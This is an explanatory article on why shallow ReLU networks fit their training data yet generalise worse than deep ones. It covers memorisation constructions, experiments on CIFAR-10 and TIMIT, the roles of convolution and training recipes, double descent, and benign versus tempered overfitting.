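# Why shallow neural networks fit their training data but generalise poorly, and what depth changes

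## Networks, depth and interpolation

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear rule to the result. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "lorry". The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with many of them is called deep. One hidden layer is enough to fit any training set, however arbitrary its labels, as long as no input appears twice with different labels. Yet on images and speech, a network with one hidden layer usually makes more mistakes on new examples than a deep one does, even when both fit their training examples perfectly. The question is what the extra layers contribute, since a network can fit the training data without them.

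### The networks

The nonlinear rule in most of what follows is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Let the input x be a list of d numbers, for instance the pixel values of an image. A network with one hidden layer of m units and a single output computes

f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘ·ReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ) + c

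Here w₁ is a list of d weights, and w₁·x multiplies each weight by the matching input and adds up the products. The bias b₁ shifts the point at which the first unit switches on, and v₁ is that unit's output weight. With the weights stacked into matrices, the same formula reads f(x) = V·ReLU(Wx + b) + c. A network with k hidden layers repeats the inner step, each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its input:

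h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), …, hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), f(x) = Vhₖ + c

Without the ReLU, the layers together would compute only a linear map plus a constant, so adding more of them would not let the network represent any new functions. The width of a network is the number of units in its largest hidden layer.

Authors count layers differently, which causes confusion. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) counts only hidden layers, so the first formula above has depth one. It also notes that usage of "deep" varies, with some authors reserving the word for depths much larger than one. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) includes the output layer and calls the same network "two-layer" or "depth 2". *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang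 and Yang, 2026) counts hidden layers, but warns readers that a lemma it borrows comes from a paper with the other convention. From here on, "two-layer" and "shallow" both mean one hidden layer plus an output layer, and "deep" means two or more hidden layers.

Both formulas describe fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, so they have many parameters (weights and biases). The smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained took colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 input numbers, and had 512 hidden units and ten outputs, one per class. It had 2,352 × 512 + 512 parameters in the hidden layer and 512 × 10 + 10 in the output layer, or 1,209,866 in all.

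A convolutional layer has far fewer weights than a fully connected one. Each of its units takes input from a small patch of the image, say 5 by 5 pixels in three colours, and the units at all positions share one set of 75 weights and a bias. The layer is a fully connected layer with most weights fixed at zero and the rest shared, two restrictions that Petersen and Zech call sparsity and weight sharing. A wide enough fully connected layer can therefore compute anything a convolutional layer can. If the convolutional layer does better on new images, the reason must be how these restrictions affect learning.

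### Training, testing and inductive bias

Training begins from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, for example by the squared difference averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves each parameter a small step downhill, again and again:

θ ← θ − η·∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L(θ) for the slopes, and η for the step size, or learning rate. Most people use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step.

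The training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong. The test error is the share it gets wrong among examples from the same distribution that were not used in training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A network interpolates when its training error is zero or nearly zero, so its generalisation gap is essentially its test error.

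Many functions can interpolate the same training set. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it end up with one of them rather than another. The bias may come from the architecture, the training method or the starting weights, and a learner has one even if nobody designed it.

### Fitting any labels with 2n + d parameters

Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels on any n distinct points in d dimensions. Their proof is short and constructs the network explicitly.

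Choose a direction u, itself a list of d numbers, and project every training point onto it, so that the point xᵢ becomes the single number zᵢ = u·xᵢ. The projections must all differ. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a suitable direction always exists. The reason is that the directions in which two given points coincide form a flat slice through the space of directions; finitely many slices cannot fill that space, so a direction drawn at random works with probability one. Number the points so that z₁ < z₂ < … < zₙ, and place one threshold just below each:

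t₁ < z₁ < t₂ < z₂ < … < tₙ < zₙ

Hidden unit j computes ReLU(u·x − tⱼ). It is off at every point before the j-th and on at the rest. Only unit 1 is on at the first point, so matching the first label gives an equation in one unknown, v₁. The second point adds only v₂, the third only v₃, and so on. The system is therefore triangular, and because each diagonal entry zᵢ − tᵢ is positive, it always has exactly one solution. The network has d + 2n parameters, with d for the direction, n for the thresholds and n for the output weights. An ordinary two-layer network with n hidden units has more, n(d + 2) + 1, because its units don't share a direction.

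Take three points with projections 1, 2 and 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels 1, −1 and 1. The equations are

0.5v₁ = 1

1.5v₁ + 0.5v₂ = −1

2.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + 0.5v₃ = 1

The first equation gives v₁ = 2. Substituting this into the second gives 3 + 0.5v₂ = −1, so v₂ = −8. The third becomes 5 − 12 + 0.5v₃ = 1, so v₃ = 16. The function fits the points exactly, but between and beyond them it goes well outside the labels' range. It is zero up to 0.5, rises to 2 at 1.5, drops to −4 at 2.5, passes through 1 at 3 as required, and is still rising when it reaches 11 at 4.

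Those values are an accident of where the thresholds went. Sliding all three down to 0, 1 and 2 leaves the system triangular (each unit is still off at the point before its own), and sliding them up to 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9 does too. All three networks have the same size and zero training error:

| Thresholds | Output weights | Value at 1.5 | Value at 2.5 | Value at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, −3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
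| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 2, −8, 16 | 2 | −4 | 11 |
| 0.9, 1.9, 2.9 | 10, −120, 1,120 | 6 | −56 | 1,011 |

The first network joins the points with straight lines. In the last, each unit switches on only 0.1 before its point, so the output weights have to be enormous to correct the output within that distance. Zhang and colleagues observe more generally that the smallest gap between a point and its threshold is the smallest eigenvalue of the triangular matrix, and that this gap can be used to bound the weights.

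In more than one dimension, the choice of u adds further freedom, since a different direction makes different points neighbours. Zhang and colleagues remark that, for linear models, it is easy to construct a perfect fit to the training data that also gives random labels on the test data. Similarly, if we add the test points to the training set here with wrong labels, the construction produces a network that has zero training error and gets every one of those test points wrong.

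Memorisation also takes few parameters by the standards of real networks. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. At 2,352 numbers per image, the construction needs 102,352 parameters, less than a tenth of the number in the 512-unit network above. It needs 50,000 hidden units, one per image, because they all share a direction. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes an earlier result for points in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane. For such points, 4 × n/d hidden ReLU units are enough, with n/d rounded up, which gives 88 units for CIFAR-10's numbers.

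Adding layers does not reduce the number of parameters needed to memorise arbitrary real labels on arbitrary distinct points by more than a constant factor. Zhang and colleagues show how to trade width for depth in their construction, but the parameter count stays of order n + d, and Yang and Yang cite proofs that any ReLU network, shallow or deep, needs a number of parameters at least proportional to n. Deep networks can use fewer parameters when the points keep a minimum distance from one another and the labels come from a finite list. Under mild conditions on both, Yang and Yang's deep networks need only about √n parameters, up to a logarithmic factor. They pack the labels of many points into the binary digits of a single number, which later layers decode. This encoding gives no reason to expect better predictions on new inputs.

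### Representing, finding, and the number of examples

Arguments about depth go wrong most often by confusing three separate questions. The first is what a network can represent, meaning whether any setting of its weights computes the desired function and how many units that takes. The second is what training finds, since gradient descent may never reach a good setting even if one exists. The third is sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a stated test error. Zhao (2026) makes the same division in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and Ye (2026) opens *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* with a list of questions that separates the three.

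The best-known result about shallow networks, the universal approximation theorem, concerns only the first question. In the form that Petersen and Zech prove, it states that a two-layer network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function to within any chosen tolerance everywhere on a closed and bounded region, provided its activation function is not a polynomial, a condition that ReLU meets. The theorem covers a whole region rather than only the n points in the memorisation result. It also implies, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) spells out, that extra layers do not enlarge the class of functions a network can approximate in principle.

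The theorem is an existence result, so it does not cover training. Its proofs assume the target function is known everywhere, whereas a learner has only examples. It also does not cover sample complexity, because it involves no training set.

The universal approximation theorem guarantees little about the size of the network needed. Zhao describes a simple construction in which hidden units build a staircase that follows the target. In one dimension, a function with slope at most ρ needs about ρ/ε steps for a tolerance of ε. In d dimensions, the analogous construction divides the region into a grid. With ten cells per axis, the grid has 10ᵈ cells, or 10²³⁵² for an image of 2,352 numbers. Some functions have far smaller representations, and depth separation theorems identify cases where only deeper networks can achieve them.

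The memorising network's output weights came from solving equations, but gradient descent need not follow that procedure. Petersen and Zech explain that because the loss is not a convex function of the weights, there is in general no guarantee of reaching its lowest point. In practice, though, fitting is easy. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary training fits even random labels on CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and concluded that whatever makes optimisation easy must differ from whatever makes networks generalise. The question about training is therefore which interpolating function it reaches.

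An artificial example shows that sample complexity can be high even when a rule is easy to represent and its training data are easy to fit. Suppose each input consists of 2,352 independent, normally distributed numbers, and the label is the sign of the first. Two hidden units represent this rule exactly, because ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) = x₁. An interpolating network is also easy to find, since the construction above works with a randomly drawn direction u and any number of examples. But that network's output depends on the input only through u·x, whose correlation with the first coordinate is typically about 1/√2,352, or 0.02. At that correlation, even the best possible guess from u·x is wrong 49.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and more examples will not improve it. By contrast, a learner whose inductive bias is to consider only rules of the form "the sign of one coordinate"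 can identify the right rule from twenty examples with a failure rate of roughly 0.2%, because each of the 2,351 wrong coordinates has only about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all twenty labels.

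## How large the difference on held-out data is

Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer network on CIFAR-10 until it classified 99.8% of the training images correctly, but it classified only 50.4% of the 10,000 test images correctly. A small version of Inception, a deep convolutional network, fitted the training images completely and reached 86.0% on the test images. The two networks differ in more than depth, since Inception also uses convolution and a different training setup. Other experiments change fewer things at once. Most date from 2013 to 2023, so their scores don't show what the best networks of 2026 achieve, but the differences within each experiment are still relevant.

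### Four networks that fit the training images

Zhang and colleagues compared four networks of similar size. Two were fully connected, one with a single hidden layer of 512 units and the other with three such layers. The third was a cut-down version of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, with two convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers. The fourth was the small Inception. The runs on true labels shown here used weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, but not data augmentation, which adds cropped, flipped or recoloured versions of the training images.

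They also trained each network on a copy of the data in which a random class replaced every label, this time without weight decay.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.80% | 50.39% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 53.35% | 100% | 10.48% |
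| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 77.36% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 86.03% | 100% | 9.78% |

All four networks fit their training data perfectly, so a failure to fit cannot explain the spread in test accuracy. Parameter count does not explain it either, because AlexNet has fewer parameters than the fully connected network with three hidden layers but scores 24 points higher.

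Two extra fully connected layers raise test accuracy by 3.0 points with weight decay and 1.9 points without it. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a difference between two scores near 50% is about 0.7 points, so chance in the choice of test images probably doesn't explain the whole 3-point gain. But Zhang and colleagues give only one figure per setting, and results might vary between training runs.

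The convolutional networks gain far more, scoring 24 to 33 points above the fully connected network with three hidden layers. Inception's score drops by about three points, to 83.0%, without batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs within each batch of examples.

With random labels, the images carry no information about the labels, so all four networks score about 10%, chance level for ten classes. The networks fitted these labels with the same learning rates and only modestly more training time. The ability to memorise therefore does not distinguish the network that scores 50% from the one that scores 86%. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks again fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew.

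### Convolution as a confounder

A fully connected layer has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) point out in *Scaling MLPs* that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network. Each weight attaches to a pixel in a new position, but the starting weights are random, so the network trains just as well as before. A convolutional network performs much worse after the same shuffle, because a patch of shuffled pixels contains no edges or corners.

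Convolution builds in the assumption that useful patterns in images are local and that the same pattern can appear anywhere. A fully connected network has to learn this from examples. Convolution also leaves far fewer weights to learn. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) gives an example in which it uses 1,792 parameters instead of more than 1.57 million.

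Convolution lowers test error even when the filters are untrained. Zhang and colleagues fitted CIFAR-10 exactly with a Gaussian kernel method, which predicts a new image's label from its similarity to each training image. On raw pixels, its test error was 46%. When they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters, the error fell to 17%, and a penalty on the weights lowered it to 15%. With every layer trained, AlexNet had an error of 22.6% and Inception 14.0%. Comparing a shallow fully connected network with a deep convolutional one therefore doesn't isolate the effect of depth, since untrained convolutional filters can produce most of the gain.

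### More units or more layers on speech

Convolution matters less for speech than for images, so speech is a better test of whether depth has an effect. Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, used TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech with 462 speakers in the training set. Each of the 1.1 million training examples describes a short stretch of sound with 1,845 numbers, and the network has to identify the phone, or speech sound. The score is the phone error rate. Every network in the table was trained on the ordinary labels with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to reduce overfitting.

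| Network | Parameters | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 50,000 units | 100 million | 23.0% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers, 2,000 units each | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Convolution and pooling, then three layers of 2,000 units | 13 million | 19.5% |

At 12 million parameters, a network with three hidden layers does 1.2 points better on held-out data than a network with one. Making the single layer fifty times wider does not eliminate the difference. Adding convolution and pooling (which keeps only the largest output in each small neighbourhood) improves the result by a further 2.4 points at nearly the same size, although the convolutional layer also adds depth.

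The advantage of depth depends on network size. At about one million parameters, Ba and Caruana's shallow and deep fully connected networks were about equally accurate, but the shallow ones fell behind as both grew. Ba and Caruana observed that the shallow networks began to overfit before they became as accurate as the deeper ones. They did not list training errors, so their results do not establish that the shallow networks fit their training data exactly. The final test set has only 24 speakers, so a one-point difference is less reliable than it would be with more speakers.

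On CIFAR-10, Ba and Caruana's fully connected network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units misclassified 57.8% of the test images. A network with one convolutional layer with pooling, followed by a layer of 30,000 units, had an error of 21.8%, and one with three convolutional layers reached 12.0%. They noted that networks without convolution did badly on these images at every depth they tried.

Their fully connected network reached 42.2% accuracy, which was lower than Zhang and colleagues' network with a single hidden layer. The two groups prepared the images differently and used different training settings, and these differences evidently affected accuracy more than an extra layer did, so scores from different papers are a poor basis for judging depth.

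### Adding convolutional layers

In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to Be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) tried to make shallow networks as accurate as possible on CIFAR-10. They fixed the parameter count at 10 million and trained networks with one to four convolutional layers on the ordinary labels. Each network also had one fully connected hidden layer, making two to five hidden layers in total.

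An automated search chose the learning rate, dropout rates and layer widths separately for each depth. Separate tuning matters because settings that suit a deep network may handicap a shallow one. The search used a statistical model of earlier results to pick the next settings to try. All the networks used data augmentation and trained on 40,000 images, because the search used the other 10,000 to compare settings.

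| Convolutional layers | Test accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | |
| 2 | 88.9% | 4.3 points |
| 3 | 91.2% | 2.3 points |
| 4 | 91.75% | 0.55 points |

Adding three convolutional layers cut the test error from 15.4% to 8.25% without increasing the number of parameters. The best of 129 networks with eight convolutional layers reached 92.78% accuracy with 5.3 million parameters, and another reached 92.77% with 2.5 million.

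The deeper networks also have more pooling stages, and each new convolutional layer widens the area of the image that a unit draws on, so these gains are not due to depth alone. With Urban and colleagues' 5-by-5-pixel filters and non-overlapping 2-by-2 pooling windows, a unit in the first convolutional layer depends on a 5-by-5 patch of the image, while one in a second convolutional layer after pooling depends on a 14-by-14 patch. The second layer can therefore combine nearby patterns before the fully connected layer mixes the whole image. The table gives only test accuracies, and because the networks were trained with dropout and augmentation, they may well not have fit their training data exactly.

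In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues at Google had earlier tested whether a larger shallow network could match a deeper one. They trained networks to read house numbers from photographs. The public dataset has about 200,000 street numbers, and an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Accuracy rose as they increased the number of hidden layers from 3 to 11. The best network had 11 hidden layers, eight of them convolutional, and reached 96.03%.

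As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged the shallower networks without adding layers. Networks with three hidden layers began to overfit at around 20 million parameters, whether the extra weights went into the convolutional or the fully connected layers. The networks with 11 hidden layers still benefited from having more than 60 million parameters. They attributed the failure of the large shallow models mainly to overfitting, but did not report training accuracies.

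They suspected that the early layers locate and separate the digits, leaving the later layers to recognise them. They did not examine what the layers computed, so their accuracy measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. The experiment also starts at three hidden layers, so it does not measure the effect of going from one hidden layer to two or three.

*The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) repeats the comparison among deeper convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, training each network five times. In plain stacks of layers, the accuracy gains shrink sharply as depth increases, which agrees with Urban and colleagues' results. Accuracy continues to improve with depth in ResNet and GoogLeNet, two designs with shorter routes through the network. However, the study's low scores make it weak evidence about how much depth adds under good training. Its 18-layer ResNet reaches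 69.8%, while Bachmann and colleagues obtained 93.2% from the same design.

### Depth, locality and weight sharing

Convolution combines two restrictions. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) removed them one at a time, starting from a shallow and a deep convolutional network. Both networks had one fully connected hidden layer. The shallow one also had one convolutional layer, and the deep one had eight.

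Removing weight sharing gave a locally connected network, in which each unit still takes input from a small patch but has its own weights. Removing the patches as well gave a fully connected network. Neyshabur set the widths so that both fully connected versions had about 256 million parameters, and trained everything with data augmentation for 400 and for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The test accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

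| Connections | 2 hidden layers, 400 epochs | 9 hidden layers, 400 epochs | 2 hidden layers, 4,000 epochs | 9 hidden layers, 4,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 84.14% | 88.84% | 87.05% | 89.79% |
| Local, no sharing | 81.52% | 86.13% | 85.86% | 86.07% |
| Fully connected | 72.77% | 64.78% | 78.63% | 63.62% |

After 400 epochs, deep networks do 4.7 points better than shallow ones with convolution and 4.6 points better with local connections. Longer training helps the shallow networks much more than the deep ones, and after 4,000 epochs the difference falls to 2.7 points with convolution and 0.2 with local connections. Among the fully connected networks, the deep one does worse than the shallow one throughout training, and is 15 points behind by the end.

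Locality has a larger effect than weight sharing at both depths. After the longer training, restricting units to patches adds 7.2 points in the shallow network and 22.5 in the deep one. Sharing the weights adds another 1.2 and 3.7 points, respectively.

The results on two other image datasets are broadly similar. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the shallow convolutional network overtook the deep one after 4,000 epochs, by 62.5% to 62.3%. On single digits from the house-number data, the deep one stayed 2.5 points ahead.

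Neyshabur's deep convolutional network is more accurate than the shallow one even though it has 1.45 million parameters, about one ninety-fifth of the shallow network's 138 million. Neyshabur concluded that the main benefit of depth is to save memory and computation. A shallow network can recover most of the lost accuracy if it is much larger and trains for much longer.

The two networks in the fully connected pair are the same size, but the results list no training accuracies. A deep network that failed to fit its training data would therefore look the same in the table as one that fitted perfectly and generalised badly. Accuracy also depends on how the weights are spread over the layers. Of two fully connected networks with two hidden layers and 256 million parameters, the one with equal numbers of units in both layers reached 75.1%, and the other reached 78.6%. That 3.5-point difference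 is larger than the one Zhang and colleagues found between one and three hidden layers.

Neyshabur then tried to make the shallow fully connected network learn locality from the data. The method, β-lasso, pushes every weight towards zero at each training step and deletes those that become too small:

θ ← θ − η·(∇L(θ) + λ·sign(θ)), then θᵢ ← 0 wherever |θᵢ| < βλ

The constant λ sets the strength of the push, and β sets how large a weight must be to avoid deletion. With β = 0, no weights are deleted, and the push alone raised the network's test accuracy from 78.63% to 82.45%. With β = 50, accuracy reached 85.19%, which closes about nine tenths of the gap to the locally connected network. The remaining weights in the first layer were concentrated on small neighbourhoods of the image, although the method has no information about which pixels are adjacent and would work equally well on shuffled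 images.

*Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) uses a penalty that pulls different weights towards common values. A three-layer fully connected network trained this way on heavily augmented CIFAR-10 images did better than one trained with β-lasso. It also learned filters that repeat one local pattern at different positions, much as a convolutional layer does. A good part of the deficit of fully connected networks in these experiments thus comes from the usual training methods, and can be reduced by methods that favour sparse or shared weights.

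### Training recipe and amount of data

Changes to the training recipe can affect accuracy more than a few extra layers do. Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015), in *How far can we go without convolution*, reached about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fully connected networks by inserting narrow linear layers and first training the network to reconstruct its inputs. Adding distorted copies of the training images raised this to 78%, which they described as 10 points below a decent convolutional network.

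Bachmann and colleagues updated the recipe by training fully connected networks of depth 6, with 1,024 units per layer and modern additions such as normalisation between layers. After 100 epochs without augmentation, the plain version scored 54.2%, close to the 53.4% of Zhang and colleagues' network with three hidden layers. After 5,000 epochs with augmentation, it scored 72.3%. A variant in which each block expands its input to four times the width and then adds the result back to the input reached 75.4%. An 18-layer ResNet reached 93.2% with augmentation.

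Changing the training recipe alone changed one fully connected network's score by 18 points, six times the gain from two extra layers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. When a shallow network trained with an old recipe is compared with a deep one trained with a new recipe, most of the difference may be unrelated to depth.

More data can also make up for the lack of convolution. Bachmann and colleagues trained the expanding variant first on ImageNet-21k, which has about 12 million labelled images, and then on CIFAR-10. The six-block network reached 91.5%, and the twelve-block network reached 94.2%, slightly above the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Without augmentation in the first stage, the six-block network reached only 69.9%, less than the same design achieved with augmentation and no additional images.

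Fully connected networks also need unusually many examples. When Bachmann and colleagues varied the computing budget C, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.35 and the best number of training examples as C^0.65. A budget ten times larger therefore calls for 2.2 times the parameters and 4.5 times the examples. For transformers, the design behind most language models, earlier work found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Bachmann and colleagues took the difference as a sign of the weak inductive bias of fully connected networks.

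Their experiment did not include a network with one hidden layer, so it does not show that such a network would benefit from data in the same way. Going from six to twelve blocks also raised the parameter count from 74 to 124 million, so the gain of 2.7 points may come partly from size. *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?* (2026) has the same problem. It uses the same training settings for a network with one hidden layer of 120 units and a deeper one, but the deeper one has 5.9 times as many parameters, so any difference between them could come from depth, width or size.

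### What depth alone accounts for

Few experiments vary depth while keeping the connection type and training recipe fixed, and only some of those also keep network size fixed. The table gives the test errors and shows whether the results include the shallower network's training accuracy. Neyshabur's test errors were measured after 4,000 epochs.

| Experiment | Connections | Hidden layers | Parameters | Test error | Training accuracy of the shallower network |
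|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Full | 1 → 3 | 1.2 → 1.7 million | 49.6% → 46.7% | 99.8% |
| Ba and Caruana, TIMIT | Full | 1 → 3 | 12 million | 23.1% → 21.9% | Not listed |
| Neyshabur, CIFAR-10 | Full | 2 → 9 | 256 million | 21.4% → 36.4% | Not listed |
| Urban and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 2 → 5 | 10 million | 15.4% → 8.25% | Not listed |
| Neyshabur, CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 2 → 9 | 138 → 1.45 million | 13.0% → 10.2% | Not listed |

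In fully connected networks, going from one hidden layer to three reduces the number of errors by only 5 or 6%, on both images and speech. Going to nine increases errors substantially, at least with Neyshabur's training recipe. In convolutional networks of equal size, adding three convolutional layers reduces the number of errors by 46%.

The benefit of depth on images therefore depends heavily on the type of layer added. It makes little sense to divide the 36-point gap between the two-layer network and Inception into separate shares for depth and convolution. In a network without convolution, two more layers raise accuracy by about 3 points. In a network that already has one convolutional layer, adding more raises accuracy by roughly 3 to 7 points on CIFAR-10, and the lower figure comes from a comparison with a shallow network that has 95 times as many parameters as the deep one.

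## Whether fitting the training data exactly is the cause

A two-layer network can memorise any training set, but this alone does not explain why it generalises poorly, because a network can memorise its training examples and still generalise. The small Inception network fitted every training label on CIFAR-10 and still got 86% of the test images right.

Preventing an exact fit does not close the gap between shallow and deep networks either. Urban and colleagues trained with dropout and data augmentation, which make an exact fit unlikely, and their shallowest network still made nearly twice as many errors as their deeper one of the same size. Exact fitting may still harm shallow networks in particular, and experiments on width can test this.

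### Width beyond the point of perfect fit

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. They shrank the images to 100 pixels and used no weight decay or dropout. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero. The test error kept falling as they added more units, and it did not rise even when the network had more parameters than training examples. It should have risen if spare capacity led to harmful memorising. CIFAR-10 gave the same result.

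Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks generalise better only because they can represent the true rule more closely. They trained a tiny network on each dataset, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced all the labels with its predictions. Any network of at least that width could then represent the rule exactly, yet test error kept falling as width increased beyond the point where training error reached zero, even when they randomised 5% of the new labels. A different optimiser that used the whole training set at each step gave almost identical results, so the randomness of stochastic gradient descent does not explain the improvement. They argued that most weight settings that give a large network zero training error would generalise very poorly, and that training must favour simple ones.

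Extra width has its limits, though: it did not help Ba and Caruana's shallow speech networks catch up with the deeper one.

### Double descent

Test error does not always fall steadily with width. In the pattern known as double descent, it falls, then rises near the interpolation threshold (the size at which a network can only just fit its training data), and then falls again. Linear regression shows why. Take 100 examples with p independent, normally distributed features and some random noise in the labels. If many weight vectors fit the data equally well, choose the shortest. The noise then adds the following amount to the squared test error, on average, as a multiple of the noise variance:

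p/(100 − p − 1) for p below 99, and 100/(p − 100 − 1) for p above 101

| Features | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise | 1.0 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

Near the threshold, the training data almost completely determines the weights, and they must be very large to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 features, small weights spread over many features can reproduce it. The table doesn't show how well the fit captures the true rule, which also depends on p.

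Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the same curve in two-layer networks trained on arithmetic tasks with partly random labels. It appeared with several activation functions and optimisers, and stronger weight decay moved the threshold to wider networks. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, derived the height of a similar peak for two simplified two-layer models with noisy labels. The peak appears when the number of examples is near d for a model with linear units and near d² for one with quadratic units. When the weight decay λ is small, the peak's height grows as λ^(−2/3), so making λ a thousand times smaller makes the peak a hundred times higher. A network can thus generalise badly because it only just manages to fit noisy data, but making it larger or penalising its weights remedies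 this without extra layers.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Noisy labels are a severe test for an interpolating network because it has to reproduce the wrong labels as well as the correct ones. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) sorted learning methods by what happens to their test error as the number of training examples grows without limit.

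| Type of overfitting | Limit of the test error in classification | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest error any method could achieve | Weighted averaging of labels, with weights that become infinite at each training point |
| Tempered | Higher than that, but better than guessing | Copying the label of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | The error of random guessing | Gaussian kernel regression with no penalty |

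Deep networks do not overfit benignly by this standard. Mallinar and colleagues flipped some of the training labels on CIFAR-10 images sorted into animals and vehicles, then trained a deep convolutional network until it fit those labels exactly. As the training set grew, the error on correctly labelled test images settled at a level that rose with the share of flipped labels. Across their classification experiments, each extra percentage point of label noise added about one percentage point of test error. On images of the digits 0 and 1, stopping training early brought the error close to zero despite the noise.

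Label noise is an unlikely explanation for the two-layer network's errors on CIFAR-10. Bachmann and colleagues' best network agreed with 94% of the test labels, and no network can predict random labelling mistakes, so probably no more than about 6% of the labels are wrong. If each percentage point of label noise adds one point of test error, fitting the wrong labels would add about 6 points, but the two-layer network misclassified half the test images.

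Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved which type occurs in two-layer ReLU networks on a very simple task. The true label is always +1, but each training label flips to −1 with probability r. The network is right about a new input if its output is positive. Their proofs use a known fact about gradient descent with very small steps and the usual classification losses. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its weights, apart from their overall scale, approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving this problem:

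minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and biases. Such a point is called a KKT point and need not be a minimum.

In one dimension, overfitting is tempered. With inputs spread evenly over an interval and enough examples, the error at any KKT point lies between constant multiples of r⁵ and √r, and at any local minimum it is proportional to r. Where a −1 label lies between two +1 labels, the network's output at such a minimum rises in a straight line from −1 at that point to +1 at the next, so it is negative over half the gap. More examples narrow the gaps but add flipped labels, so the total length of the misclassified stretches stays about the same.

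Overfitting is benign in high dimensions if the inputs are uniform on a sphere, r is below a fixed constant, and d is at least of order n², up to logarithmic factors. The theorem also assumes that training reaches a KKT point whose ‖θ‖² is within a factor of order 1/√r of the smallest possible. The error then shrinks exponentially as d grows. Random inputs in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so the weights that fit a flipped example hardly respond to a new input. The biases make the output positive nearly everywhere. A second theorem drops the assumption about ‖θ‖², but it fixes the output weights and requires r to be at most of order 1/m², where m is the number of hidden units, and d at least of order n⁴m⁴.

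This result depends on the biases. Without them, a network with two hidden units that fits even one −1 label is wrong on at least half of all inputs. One of its output weights must be negative, so the output can be positive only where the other unit is active, which is half the sphere.

Image datasets are far from meeting these conditions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples, so n² is 2.5 billion, while each input in Zhang and colleagues' experiments has 2,352 numbers. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) lowers the requirement to d of order n, for shallow networks whose units pass on a small fraction of each negative input instead of outputting zero. On CIFAR-10, n is still about 21 times d.

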